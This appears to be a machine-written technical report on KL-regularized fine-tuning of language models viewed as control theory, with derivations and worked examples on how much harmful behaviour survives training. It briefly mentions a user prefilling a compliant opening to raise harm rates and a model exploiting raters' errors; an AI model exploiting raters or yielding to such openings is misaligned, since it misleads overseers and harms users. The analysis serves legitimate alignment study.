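# Alignment as reweighting a base model's default behavior: what control-cost theory predicts about fine-tuning

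## The idea of a default behavior and a cost for changing it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it until its probabilities match how text continues in a very large collection. The result is called a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of this later training uses a reward, a number that rates each response, to make highly rated responses more probable.

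When developers align a language model, meaning they fine-tune it to behave as people intend, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, as *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) notes. This has the same mathematics as a branch of control theory in which a system has a default behavior and a controller is penalized for every departure from it. The best controlled behavior is then the default with each outcome's probability multiplied by an exponential of its value. Someone who knows the base model and the reward can therefore, in principle, work out which of the base model's behaviors will remain after fine-tuning.

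### The default and the price of leaving it

Control theorists call the default behavior the passive dynamics, meaning what the system does when the controller does nothing. For a language model, the passive dynamics are the base model's output probabilities. The control cost measures how far the new behavior departs from the default, and it is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outcomes that the new behavior produces. It is zero only if the behavior hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

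*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a coin that is fair by default. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The controller may bias the coin, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. That change costs about 0.11 nats, and the remaining heads cost 0.27 on average, for a total of 0.38. Leaving the coin fair would cost 0.5 on average, less than the 0.69 nats it would cost to eliminate heads.

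The divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief half the time. Reducing that to one time in a hundred gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, while the opposite change, from one in a hundred to a half, gives 1.61. Making a rare behavior common requires a large divergence, and the divergence is infinite if the new behavior gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the default.

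The cost weight β multiplies the control cost, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its default. Training penalizes departures from the reference model, which is either the base model or a later checkpoint (a copy of the model saved further along in training). A disposition is a measurable tendency to respond in a certain way, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. A mode is a set of related outputs, such as all the replies that endorse the false belief, that together have a definite share of the model's probability.

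### Control theory: paying a system to behave differently

In an ordinary decision problem, an agent picks from a list of actions, and each action fixes the probabilities of what happens next. In Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. Its cost is the KL divergence between those probabilities and the passive ones, which describe how the system behaves without control. Todorov described the uncontrolled system as one that "likes to behave" in one way "but can be paid" to behave in another. Before each step, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, positive for states it makes more likely and negative for states it makes less likely. After the step, it pays or collects the price of the state that occurred. The average payment is exactly the KL divergence.

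Todorov used a KL cost to make the computation easier. The usual methods search over actions at every state, and the best action now depends on the best actions later. With a KL cost, solving a set of linear equations replaces this search. On a test problem of driving a car up a hill, Todorov found his method about 10 times faster than one standard algorithm and 100 times faster than another.

The optimal controller also changes the default behavior sparingly. In one of Todorov's examples, an agent wanders at random over a network of paths until it reaches a goal. Where every available path leads to the goal equally fast, the best controller leaves the random wandering as it is and incurs no control cost. Where only one path is good, the controller favors it, at a control cost of 0.6. Goals that the system can reach in many ways therefore have a lower control cost than goals it can reach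 in only one. This matters for language models because most questions have many acceptable answers.

A year earlier, the physicist Hilbert Kappen had published a closely related result for systems that move continuously under noise, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*. His controller adds a push to the system's motion rather than setting probabilities directly, and the cost of the push grows with the square of its size. One of his examples is a particle that drifts toward a wall with two slits. While the wall is far away, the best policy is to steer toward the midpoint and leave the choice of slit open, because noise alone will probably carry the particle near one of them. The controller should aim for a particular slit only when the particle is closer to the wall. Todorov later showed that Kappen's quadratic cost is also a KL divergence between the pushed and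 unpushed motion, which makes the continuous problem a special case of the discrete one.

The two men worked independently. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) reports that both built on the same older results, which nobody had used to solve a control problem for more than 30 years. Robotics researchers then took up Kappen's version, and *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) covers that history in detail.

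Dvijotham and Todorov say the framework's main restriction is that a controller can produce only outcomes that could also happen by chance, however unlikely. This is a problem for robots, because disturbances can push a robot in directions its motors cannot. A language model fits the framework more easily because its "next state" is the text so far plus one more token, and training can in principle change the probability of any token.

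### Economics and the brain

Economists derived similar formulas independently. Mattsson and Weibull (2002) considered a decision-maker who must exert effort to carry out the intended choice reliably. If the cost of effort is the KL divergence from a default pattern of choice, each option's probability is proportional to its default probability times an exponential of its value, so better options become more likely but mistakes remain possible. In Matějka and McKay (2015), the cost is for acquiring information about the options, and the choice probabilities take the same form. But the default in that model is the agent's average pattern of choice across situations, so it changes when the stakes change. A base model is more like the fixed default in Mattsson and Weibull, because pretraining determines it before any reward is applied.

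In neuroscience, the idea has had to explain how behavior can be both flexible and stubborn. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, proposed that the brain plans around a default policy, a set of probabilities for what to do in each situation, and treats departures from it as costly. On this account, the brain stores a map of where the default policy tends to lead. The map does not depend on the current goal, so it stays useful when the goal changes. In simulation, the model reproduced the result of a classic experiment in which rats explored a maze with two rewarding end boxes and then received a shock in one of them. On the next trial, the rats avoided the path to that box, although taking that path had never led them to a shock.

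The same default can produce stubborn habits once experience has shaped it. Piray and Daw simulated an agent whose default shifted toward the actions it took often, and trained it for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in one room of a four-room maze. The agent did better with the trained default than with an unbiased one when the goal moved within that room, but when the goal moved to a different room, it kept entering the old one. This habit was stronger when the model gave more weight to the control cost.

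The control-cost model explains the Stroop effect in the same way. In the Stroop task, people must name the ink color of a word that spells some other color, and they often read the word instead. Reading is far more practiced, so naming the color is improbable under the default and costs more to do reliably. The model predicts errors and predicts that a large enough reward will offset them, as experimenters have found when they pay for correct answers. When there is no reward, the model's behavior equals the default. That fits the finding that a cue associated with a food still steers rats toward the lever that delivers it when they are no longer hungry.

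The simulations are limited evidence because they reproduce patterns that were already in the literature. Piray and Daw also point out that the control cost alone can explain the habit and Stroop effects, so those effects do not support the more ambitious claim about planning maps. The model also plans incorrectly when chance decides the outcome. If a branch leads to a gain or a loss of 10 with equal probability, the model plans as though it could choose the gain. When Piray and Daw wrote, it was untested whether people make the same mistake. Still, the model shows how the same default can help or hinder, depending on how far the new goal is from the old one, and the same should hold for a pretrained model.

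### From melodies to language models

KL control reached neural sequence models through music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The melodies it then produced wandered, and 63.3% of their notes belonged to stretches that repeated one note excessively. The researchers wrote a reward from rules of music theory, kept a frozen copy of the trained network as the default, and trained a second network to earn reward while staying close to the copy. They cited Todorov and Kappen for the method. (Their constant *c* plays the role of β.)

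Excessive repetition fell to between 0.0% and 0.03% in the three variants tied to the copy. The size of the reward mattered a good deal. Repetition carried a penalty of 100, whereas a melody with a unique highest note received a reward of only 3, and the share of melodies with that feature did not rise. A version trained on the music rules alone, without the tie to the copy, chose notes that were essentially random when measured against the original network. Listeners preferred all three tied variants to the original.

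The variant that mixed the frozen copy's probabilities directly into its output still produced runs of repeated notes that a listener could hear, even though its score for excessive repetition was close to zero. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the original network's strong preference for repeating notes. This mismatch between the metric and the output also occurs with language models.

Three years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same penalty to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to pick the best of four continuations, trained a reward model to predict their picks, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, against that reward model. With 5,000 such comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive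 sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the model within the range of texts on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task's definition. People judged only style, so the reward specified a small part of the wanted behavior, and the researchers relied on the default to keep the text coherent and on topic. The default in those tasks was a version of GPT-2 that they had first trained further on a collection of books, and they penalized departures from that checkpoint. A prediction about those tasks should therefore start from that checkpoint rather than the raw base model.

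The recipe became the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) traces the line from Todorov and Kappen through the melody work and GPT-2 to the larger systems that followed.

### Is the base model a prior or a starting point?

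In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued that this kind of training is better described as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and reweights it by how well each possibility fits the evidence to produce a posterior. In their account, the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the fine-tuned model approximates the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive, and β is 1. The ideal fine-tuned model then produces the same distribution of texts as sampling from the base model and keeping only the texts the reader finds inoffensive. Halving β has the same effect as requiring two independent readers to approve.

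The mathematics behind the equivalence was already known. Dvijotham and Todorov had noted that the identity behind linearly solvable control had been used earlier to characterize Bayesian posteriors. Korbak, Perez and Buckley added a claim about which description explains the success of RLHF. They observe that training for reward alone, without the penalty, has an optimum that puts all probability on the best-scoring text, or texts if several tie, even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. Other methods, which match a target distribution without maximizing a reward, work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that distribution matching explains RLHF's success.

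That argument shows that something must preserve variety, but not that the base model's variety is the right kind to preserve. Other alignment researchers raised this objection in an online discussion. They held that a model acting in the world should choose whichever output looks best given what it knows, and that choosing at random is rarely best. If users want ten different drafts, developers should reward difference directly. On this view, staying close to web text is a practical convenience that keeps the model exploring and slows change enough for the reward model to keep up. One participant added that when fine-tuning changes a model only a little, many methods of limiting the change work, and the explicit penalty may be unnecessary.

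Defenders of the Bayesian reading answered that the critics were counting on good feedback for hard tasks, such as telling the truth about matters that no rater can check. If such feedback never becomes available, they argued, staying close to existing text is one of the few protections against a model that exploits the raters' errors. And if the goal is a good predictor of text conditioned on some property, the posterior is that predictor.

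People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. For a model that answers questions from human knowledge, the base model's probabilities contain information worth keeping. The case for keeping them is weaker for a model that calls a search engine and acts on the results. A simple reweighting of whole transcripts would raise the probability of favorable search results, as if the model controlled them. Piray and Daw's planner makes the same error with chance outcomes.

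The dispute matters less for prediction than its participants might suggest, because a prior and a starting point lead to the same optimum if the penalty and the reward are the same. The Bayesian reading does usefully distinguish two ways of failing, since the target distribution may be wrong or training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments.

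On any reading, a developer with a base model, a reward and a chosen β will want to know which of the base model's dispositions will survive fine-tuning, and whether training can remove a harmful mode or only make it rare.

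## Writing fine-tuning as a control problem

To predict what survives fine-tuning, we need a formula for the best fine-tuned model and the conditions under which the formula holds. Todorov derives both in a few lines of algebra.

### From a search to a linear equation

Let s be the current state of a system and s′ a possible next state. Write p(s′|s) for the passive dynamics and u(s′|s) for the probabilities that the controller sets in their place. Each state also has a cost q(s), which is high for bad states. In Todorov's formulation, one step costs

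q(s) + KL(u‖p) = q(s) + Σ u(s′|s) log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The control cost has a weight of 1 for now, and β comes in later.

The best u depends on costs that are still to come. Control theorists collect these in the cost-to-go v(s), the expected total cost from s onward under the best possible control. It obeys the Bellman equation, in which the cost-to-go equals the cost of the present step plus the expected cost-to-go from the next state, for whichever u makes the total smallest:

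v(s) = q(s) + min over u of Σ u(s′|s) { log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ) + v(s′) }.

Todorov avoided the usual search for that minimum by substituting z(s) = exp(−v(s)). He called z the desirability of a state, because it is large where little cost lies ahead. Since v(s′) equals −log z(s′), the two terms in braces merge into one logarithm:

log( u(s′|s) / ( p(s′|s) z(s′) ) ).

Averaged over u, this is almost the KL divergence between u and the products p(s′|s)z(s′). The only obstacle is that the products don't sum to 1. Let G(s) be their sum, Σ p(s′|s)z(s′). Dividing each product by G(s) turns them into proper probabilities, and the Bellman equation becomes

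v(s) = q(s) − log G(s) + min over u of KL( u ‖ pz/G ).

Only the last term depends on u. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best controller is therefore

u∗(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / G(s).

The last term is then zero, and exponentiating what remains gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

This equation is linear, because each state's desirability is a weighted sum of the desirabilities of the states that can follow it. Todorov first obtained the result with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimizing under a constraint (here, that the probabilities sum to 1). He noted that the factor z(s′) is the same whichever state the system comes from. The optimal controller only makes good states more likely, and the passive dynamics determine the details of how the system reaches them.

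If we replace each z on the right-hand side of the linear equation with its own equation, and continue until every path reaches a final state, we find that z(s) is the expected value of exp(−total state cost) over runs of the uncontrolled system, which follow the passive dynamics from s. *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) shows that this average also equals exp(−v(s)), so we can work out how well the best controller would do by observing the system without a controller.

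### The same equations for text

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, explain how language models fit this framework. Fine-tuning maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Dividing that objective by β and reversing its sign gives Todorov's cost, with −reward/β as the state cost.

| Control problem | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the response so far |
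| Next state | The same text plus one token |
| Passive dynamics | The base model's next-token probabilities |
| Controlled dynamics | The fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities |
| State cost | Zero until the response ends, then −reward/β |
| Desirability | The average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's continuations |

Write π₀ for the reference model, taken here to be the base model, y for a complete response with reward r(y), s for a partial text, and sa for that text with the token a at the end. Because there is no cost before the end, G(s) equals z(s), and the optimal controller becomes a rule for the next token:

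π∗(a|s) = π₀(a|s) z(sa) / z(s).

The desirability z(s) is the average of z(sa) over the base model's choices of token, so the optimal fine-tuned model makes a token more probable exactly when the token raises the desirability of the text. Under the base model, the expected change in desirability is zero. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses this property to treat language and image models together. (Its β is the inverse of the β used here.)

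Multiplying the next-token rule over all the tokens of a response gives the probability of the whole response. Each z in a numerator cancels the same z in the next denominator. Only the last numerator, exp(r(y)/β), and the first denominator remain:

π∗(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the desirability of the prompt. This is exponential reweighting. *PITA* (2025) gives a proof in the opposite direction, starting from the last token and working back by induction.

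A shorter proof ignores tokens altogether. For any model π, substituting the definition of π∗ shows that

expected reward − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π∗).

The term β log Z is the same for every π, so the left side is largest when π equals π∗. Any other model falls short of this maximum by β times its divergence from π∗. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, rewrite the objective this way and stress that the formula follows from the objective, whatever algorithm the developer uses.

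Desirability depends only on the base model, the reward and β, so a developer can estimate it before any fine-tuning by sampling responses from the base model and averaging exp(r/β). But rare responses can dominate the average. Todorov warned that uncontrolled runs may seldom reach the low-cost states. Suppose β is 0.1, and the base model produces a response with a reward of 1 once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise earns 0. Each good response counts about 22,000 times as much as a bad one, so the true desirability is about 3.2, and the optimum produces good responses 69% of the time. Yet a sample of 1,000 responses would contain no good ones about nine times in ten, and the developer would then conclude that fine-tuning changes nothing.

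### A worked example

Suppose a base model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 20% of the time and with compliance the other 80%. If 5% of the replies that open with a refusal still end harmfully, and 90% of those that open with compliance do, the overall rate of harm is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90, or 73%.

Now let harmless replies earn 1 and harmful ones 0, with β = 0.25. A harmless reply gets a weight of exp(1/0.25), about 54.6, and a harmful reply gets a weight of 1. The desirabilities follow by averaging:

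- after a refusal, 0.95 × 54.6 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 51.9
- after a compliant opening, 0.10 × 54.6 + 0.90 × 1 ≈ 6.36
- at the prompt, 0.20 × 51.9 + 0.80 × 6.36 ≈ 15.5

By the next-token rule, the optimal model refuses with probability 0.20 × 51.9 / 15.5, which is 67%. It complies the other 33% of the time. The whole-response formula gives the full picture:

| Response | Base model | Weight | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
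| Refusal, harmless ending | 19% | 54.6 | 67.05% |
| Refusal, harmful ending | 1% | 1 | 0.06% |
| Compliance, harmless ending | 8% | 54.6 | 28.23% |
| Compliance, harmful ending | 72% | 1 | 4.65% |

Harm falls from 73% to about 4.7%. Nearly all of what remains follows a compliant opening, where the rate is 0.90 × 1 / 6.36, or about 14%. After a refusal it is about 0.1%. The distinction matters if someone other than the model can choose the opening, for instance a user who supplies the first words of the reply. That user would see three times as much harm as the overall figure suggests. (A later section takes up the evidence on harmful openings.)

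The optimum diverges from the base model by 1.07 nats. About 0.52 of this comes from choosing refusals more often, another 0.52 from steering compliant openings toward harmless endings, and the remaining 0.03 from improving the endings of refusals. The expected reward is 0.953, and subtracting the control cost of 0.27 at β = 0.25 leaves 0.685. Eliminating harm completely would raise the reward to 1, but it would also raise the divergence to 1.31 nats and the control cost to 0.327, leaving 0.673. At this β, removing the last few percent of harm adds slightly more control cost than reward.

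### Four consequences

Suppose that every response of kind A earns the reward r(A) and every response of kind B earns r(B). Adding up the whole-response formula over each kind gives π∗(A) = π₀(A) exp(r(A)/β) / Z, and the same for B. Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

π∗(A) / π∗(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

This odds rule means that fine-tuning multiplies the odds between the two kinds of reply by exp(reward gap/β). In the example, the odds of a harmful reply begin at 2.7 to 1, and dividing them by 54.6 gives 0.05 to 1, or a probability of 4.7%. The calculation does not depend on the replies' openings. Because the exponent is the gap divided by β, halving β squares the multiplier, which would reduce the probability of a harmful reply to 0.09%.

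The rule requires a constant reward within each kind, and using average rewards instead can make its predictions badly wrong. In the example, refusals earn 0.95 on average and compliant openings earn 0.10. Putting the 0.85 gap into the rule multiplies the odds of refusal by 30 and predicts refusals 88% of the time. The correct multiplier is the ratio of the desirabilities, 51.9/6.36, or 8.2, which gives the 67% found above. The average reward understates the value of a compliant opening because it leaves out the chance to steer the rest of the reply toward a harmless ending.

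When two responses have equal rewards, the gap is zero and the multiplier is 1, so their relative odds stay the same. Harmless refusals therefore outnumber harmless compliant replies by 19 to 8 in both the base model and the optimum. The reward is higher only for harmless endings, but refusals rise from 20% to 67% because they already made up most of the base model's harmless replies. A developer who saw that rise might wrongly suppose that refusing itself was rewarded.

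A finite reward cannot make a possible output impossible, or an impossible one possible, because the factor exp(r/β) that multiplies each output's probability is always positive and finite. In the example, increasing the reward gap from 1 to about 3.7 would reduce harm to one reply in a million, but only an infinite penalty would bring it to zero. A language model ordinarily gives every token some probability above zero. Any harmful reply that the base model could produce therefore remains possible at the optimum, however rare.

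The last consequence is that if every continuation of a partial text s earns the same reward c, the optimal model continues s exactly as the base model would. In that case z(s) and every z(sa) equal exp(c/β), so their ratio is 1 and the next-token rule reduces to π∗(a|s) = π₀(a|s). The same argument applies at each later token. Todorov's random walker kept wandering when every path was equally good for the same reason.

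Suppose the rater in the worked example instead reads only the opening, and gives 1 to every refusal and 0 to every compliant opening. With the same β, the optimal model refuses 93% of the time and harm falls to 10.8%. This drop comes entirely from the change in openings. After a compliant opening, the model still ends harmfully 90% of the time, as it did before training, whereas training with the rater who judged endings reduced that figure to 14%.

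### When the formula is exact

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) lists three conditions under which the optimum is unique. The conditions are that β is positive, that the reward has an upper bound, so that the average of exp(r/β) is finite, and that the new model gives positive probability only to responses the reference model could also produce.

A trained model may still not reach the optimum. The formula gives the best distribution for each prompt separately, with no limit on what the model can represent, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Fan also points out that many practical algorithms optimize approximations to the objective and are not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

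Zhou and colleagues found a clear case in which the usual training missed correct behavior that was within the base model's reach. The task was to trace a path through a star-shaped graph, from the center along the one arm that leads to a given goal. In pretraining, the model had learned the shortcut of picking an arm at random, so with five arms it was right a fifth of the time. That probability is high enough that reweighting with a reward for correct paths should make them dominant at a small β. But REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts the model's parameters directly, never did better than the shortcut. When the researchers instead kept the parameters fixed and reweighted the model's token probabilities with learned estimates of future reward, accuracy was nearly perfect.

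The formula also requires that, for any reweighting of the possible next states, some way of acting produces it (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026, *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*). Deterministic problems always satisfy this requirement. Text generation is deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The choice of token is random, but fine-tuning directly changes its probabilities.

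Tools and users break the condition, because a model cannot choose what a search engine returns or what a user writes next. Zhou and colleagues give the equations for this more general case. At the model's own tokens, the calculation still averages exponentials. At a random event outside the model's control, it takes the plain average of the possible next values and only then exponentiates it.

The order of these operations can change the answer. Suppose a model either answers from memory, for a guaranteed reward of 0.7, or runs a search that succeeds half the time and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The base model does each half the time, and β is again 0.25. The search is worth 0.5 on average, so the optimal model uses it 31% of the time and earns an average of 0.64. Reweighting whole transcripts instead gives a successful search a weight of 54.6 and a failed one a weight of 1. This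 makes the search seem worth 0.83, so the reweighted model chooses it 63% of the time. Searches succeed 98% of the time in the reweighted transcripts, but real searches still succeed only half the time. A model that searched 63% of the time would therefore earn an average of 0.57, less than the base model's 0.60.

A developer would make this mistake by collecting transcripts, weighting them by exp(reward/β) and training the model to imitate its own actions in them. The underlying problem is risk-seeking, which *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) analyzes in a wider class of control problems. When a controller applies this kind of exponential average to outcomes it cannot choose, it prefers uncertain outcomes to certain ones with the same mean. The paper shows that a risk-seeking controller behaves as though a second player were helping it reduce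 costs. In the search example, that player would be the search engine.

If each reply in a conversation has its own reward, a developer can avoid the problem by treating the conversation so far, including the user's messages, as the prompt. The formula is then exact for that reply. But when the reward comes only at the end of a long task with many tool calls, predicting the optimum requires a model of how the tools respond.

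### Applying the equations without retraining

The next-token rule also gives a way to control a base model without changing its parameters. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to score partial responses. As the base model generates text, their system multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the score of the text including that token and λ corresponds to 1/β.

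This has the form of exponential reweighting, but V is the plain average reward of the base model's continuations, not β times the logarithm of the desirability. The rule is optimal for a controller that adjusts one token and leaves the rest to the base model. Because the system applies the rule at every token, it undervalues openings that later tokens could improve. In the worked example, the system refuses 88% of the time, the same rate as when average rewards were put into the odds rule. Harm falls to 1.8%, below the optimum's 4.7%, but the divergence rises to 1.31 nats, which is enough for a controller to eliminate harm completely.

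Zhou and colleagues constructed a case in which the shortcut also loses reward. One branch always earns 0.1. On the other, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise earns 0. As β approaches zero, controlled decoding always takes the safe branch, because 0.1 exceeds the other branch's average of 0.05. The optimal policy takes the other branch and follows the path that earns 1.

Their method, Q♯, learns the full distribution of rewards that the base model's continuations would earn and computes the desirability from that. One learned network works for many values of β. Using the correct average made Q♯ slightly more accurate than controlled decoding, with much lower divergence. On grade-school arithmetic problems with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, controlled decoding raised accuracy from 69.1% to 77.8% with a divergence of 6.39, while Q♯ raised it to 78.4% with a divergence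 of 2.65. On harder competition problems with Llama 3.1 8B, controlled decoding raised accuracy from 43.9% to 45.3% with a divergence of 26.8, while Q♯ raised it to 46.7% with a divergence of 8.69.

Image generators fit the same framework. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. In *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), the state is the partly denoised image, the passive dynamics are the pretrained model's denoising steps, and the reward applies only to the finished image. The controller multiplies the probability of each possible next image by an exponential factor, as in Todorov's equations, and this change incurs a control cost. The framework also allows control costs other than the KL divergence, which the next section covers. The noise in these steps comes from the generator itself, unlike a search engine's results,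 so the controller may legitimately reweight it.

Diffusion models raise two complications that text models don't. First, a language model receives its prompt from outside, whereas a diffusion model draws its own starting noise, and some starting points lead to better images than others. Yang and colleagues therefore let the controller reweight the first draw as well. Second, the reweighted steps are hard to sample from, because a language model can compare a finite list of tokens but a denoising step has a continuum of possible results. They therefore train a denoiser whose finished images follow the optimal distribution, without requiring each intermediate step to match the formula. They keep the pretrained network frozen and add a small network that learns only the correction. In tests with Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, this arrangement had higher win rates in preference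 comparisons than the pretrained model.

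## Choosing the strength and form of the control cost

This report has so far treated β and the KL divergence as fixed, but a developer chooses both. These choices determine how rare a bad mode becomes and whether it can disappear.

### The reward needed to make a mode rare

Suppose a harmful mode makes up a share p of a base model's replies, and every other reply earns more than a harmful one by the same gap. Solving the odds rule for the gap that cuts the mode's share to ε gives

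gap = β [ log( p/(1−p) ) + log( (1−ε)/ε ) ].

With p = 0.3, β = 0.1 and a target of one in a million, the gap is about 1.3. The gap is proportional to β, so at β = 0.01 a gap of 0.13 is enough. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

Making the mode rarer takes steadily more reward but hardly any more divergence:

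| Share left of a 30% mode | Reward gap needed at β = 0.1 | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 0.309 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.350 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.30 | 0.357 nats |
| None | Infinite | 0.357 nats |

Deleting the mode multiplies the probability of every other reply by 1/(1−p), so the divergence is −log(1−p). Here that is 0.36 nats, so the control cost at β = 0.1 is only 0.036 units of reward. The divergence becomes large only when the mode accounts for most of the model's replies, reaching 4.6 nats for a mode with a 99% share.

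Removing the mode completely has a small control cost, but the optimum still keeps it because of how that cost changes near zero. As the mode's share shrinks, the control cost saved per unit of probability restored to it grows without limit. The optimum is the small share at which this rate equals the reward gap. In the one-in-a-million case, deleting the mode completely would score only about one ten-millionth of a unit of reward below the optimum, so a very rare mode and an absent one score almost the same under the objective.

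The same arithmetic shows why a small divergence is poor evidence that a model has kept its old behaviors. The ordinary penalty stays small even when the new model loses the 30% mode. Reversing the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, which averages over the base model's outputs instead of the new model's. It is 3.5 nats when the mode's probability falls to one in a million, and infinite if the mode disappears.

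In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this asymmetry in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems until just before its score on held-out problems began to fall, then continued training with a penalty for diverging from that checkpoint. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. (DeepSeek-R1's developers used 0.001.) Raising β sharply reduced the ordinary KL divergence but reduced the forward divergence much less. To address this, the researchers added a correct answer sampled from the checkpoint to each group of training answers, so that the model kept training on solutions it might otherwise lose.

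### Costs that allow an exact zero

The form of the control cost determines whether the optimum can delete a mode. Let x be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. An f-divergence is the average of f(x) over the base model's responses, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The KL divergence uses x log x, the forward KL divergence uses −log x, and a chi-square cost uses ½(x−1)². For small changes the three costs are nearly equal, so comparing them at the same β is fair.

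Take three responses with base shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and let β be 0.4:

| Response | Base model | Reward | KL | Forward KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5 | 1 | 0.830 | 0.778 | 0.859 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.064 | 0 |

The KL optimum leaves the worst response 2.7%, and the chi-square optimum leaves it nothing. Under the chi-square cost, each response that remains has

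x = 1 + (r − λ)/β,

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If all three responses remained, λ would be the base model's average reward, 0.65, and the worst response would have a ratio of −0.625. A probability can't be negative, so the optimum gives that response zero and divides everything between the other two, which raises λ to 0.7125. At any β above 0.65 the worst response would have survived.

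For a general f-divergence, the optimum solves f′(x) = (r − λ)/β, where f′ is the slope of f. A response drops to zero when

r ≤ λ + β f′(0).

If the cost's slope at zero is minus infinity, no finite reward is low enough to delete a response. This is true of the KL divergence in both directions and of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure. The chi-square cost has a slope of −1 at zero, so a low enough finite reward can delete a response. The same is possible with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

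With β = 0.1, a chi-square cost reduces the 30% mode's probability to zero once the reward gap reaches β/(1−p), about 0.14. Under the KL cost, a gap of 1.3 only reduces it to one in a million, and the forward KL cost requires a gap of about 30,000 to reach that level. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the forward KL optimum as βπ₀/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, so a bad response's share shrinks only in inverse proportion to the gap. This optimum can also give probability to a top-scoring response that the base model could never produce.

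A language model trained with a chi-square cost could only approach zero probability, because its token probabilities stay positive. For the KL divergence, applying the cost to whole replies is the same as applying it to each step, because the expected divergences of the steps add up to the divergence of the whole reply. The choice matters for other f-divergences, which don't add up this way.

Applying the control cost to each step instead of the whole reply can change the result substantially. In the earlier refusal example, the KL optimum left 4.7% of replies harmful. At the same β of 0.25, a chi-square cost on the whole reply leaves none. Applying the chi-square cost separately to the opening and the ending, as Yang and colleagues apply an f-divergence to each denoising step, leaves 18.5% harmful. This is because 90% of the base model's endings are harmful after a compliant opening. Removing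 them all at that step would require a reward gap of 2.5, but the gap in this example is 1.

### An objective that favors a few answers

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than their base models. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself often specifies this narrow result, whereas the usual explanation is poor exploration or imperfect training. They call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability, and they show two ways in which the KL optimum fails to be multimodal.

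When β is small, even a slight difference in reward greatly changes the odds between two responses. At β = 0.001, if two responses are equally probable under the base model and one scores 0.1 more, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, as is common for correct answers when a program marks each answer right or wrong, the odds stay the same as in the base model. Lowering β therefore won't help a correct answer that the base model rarely gives catch up with other correct answers.

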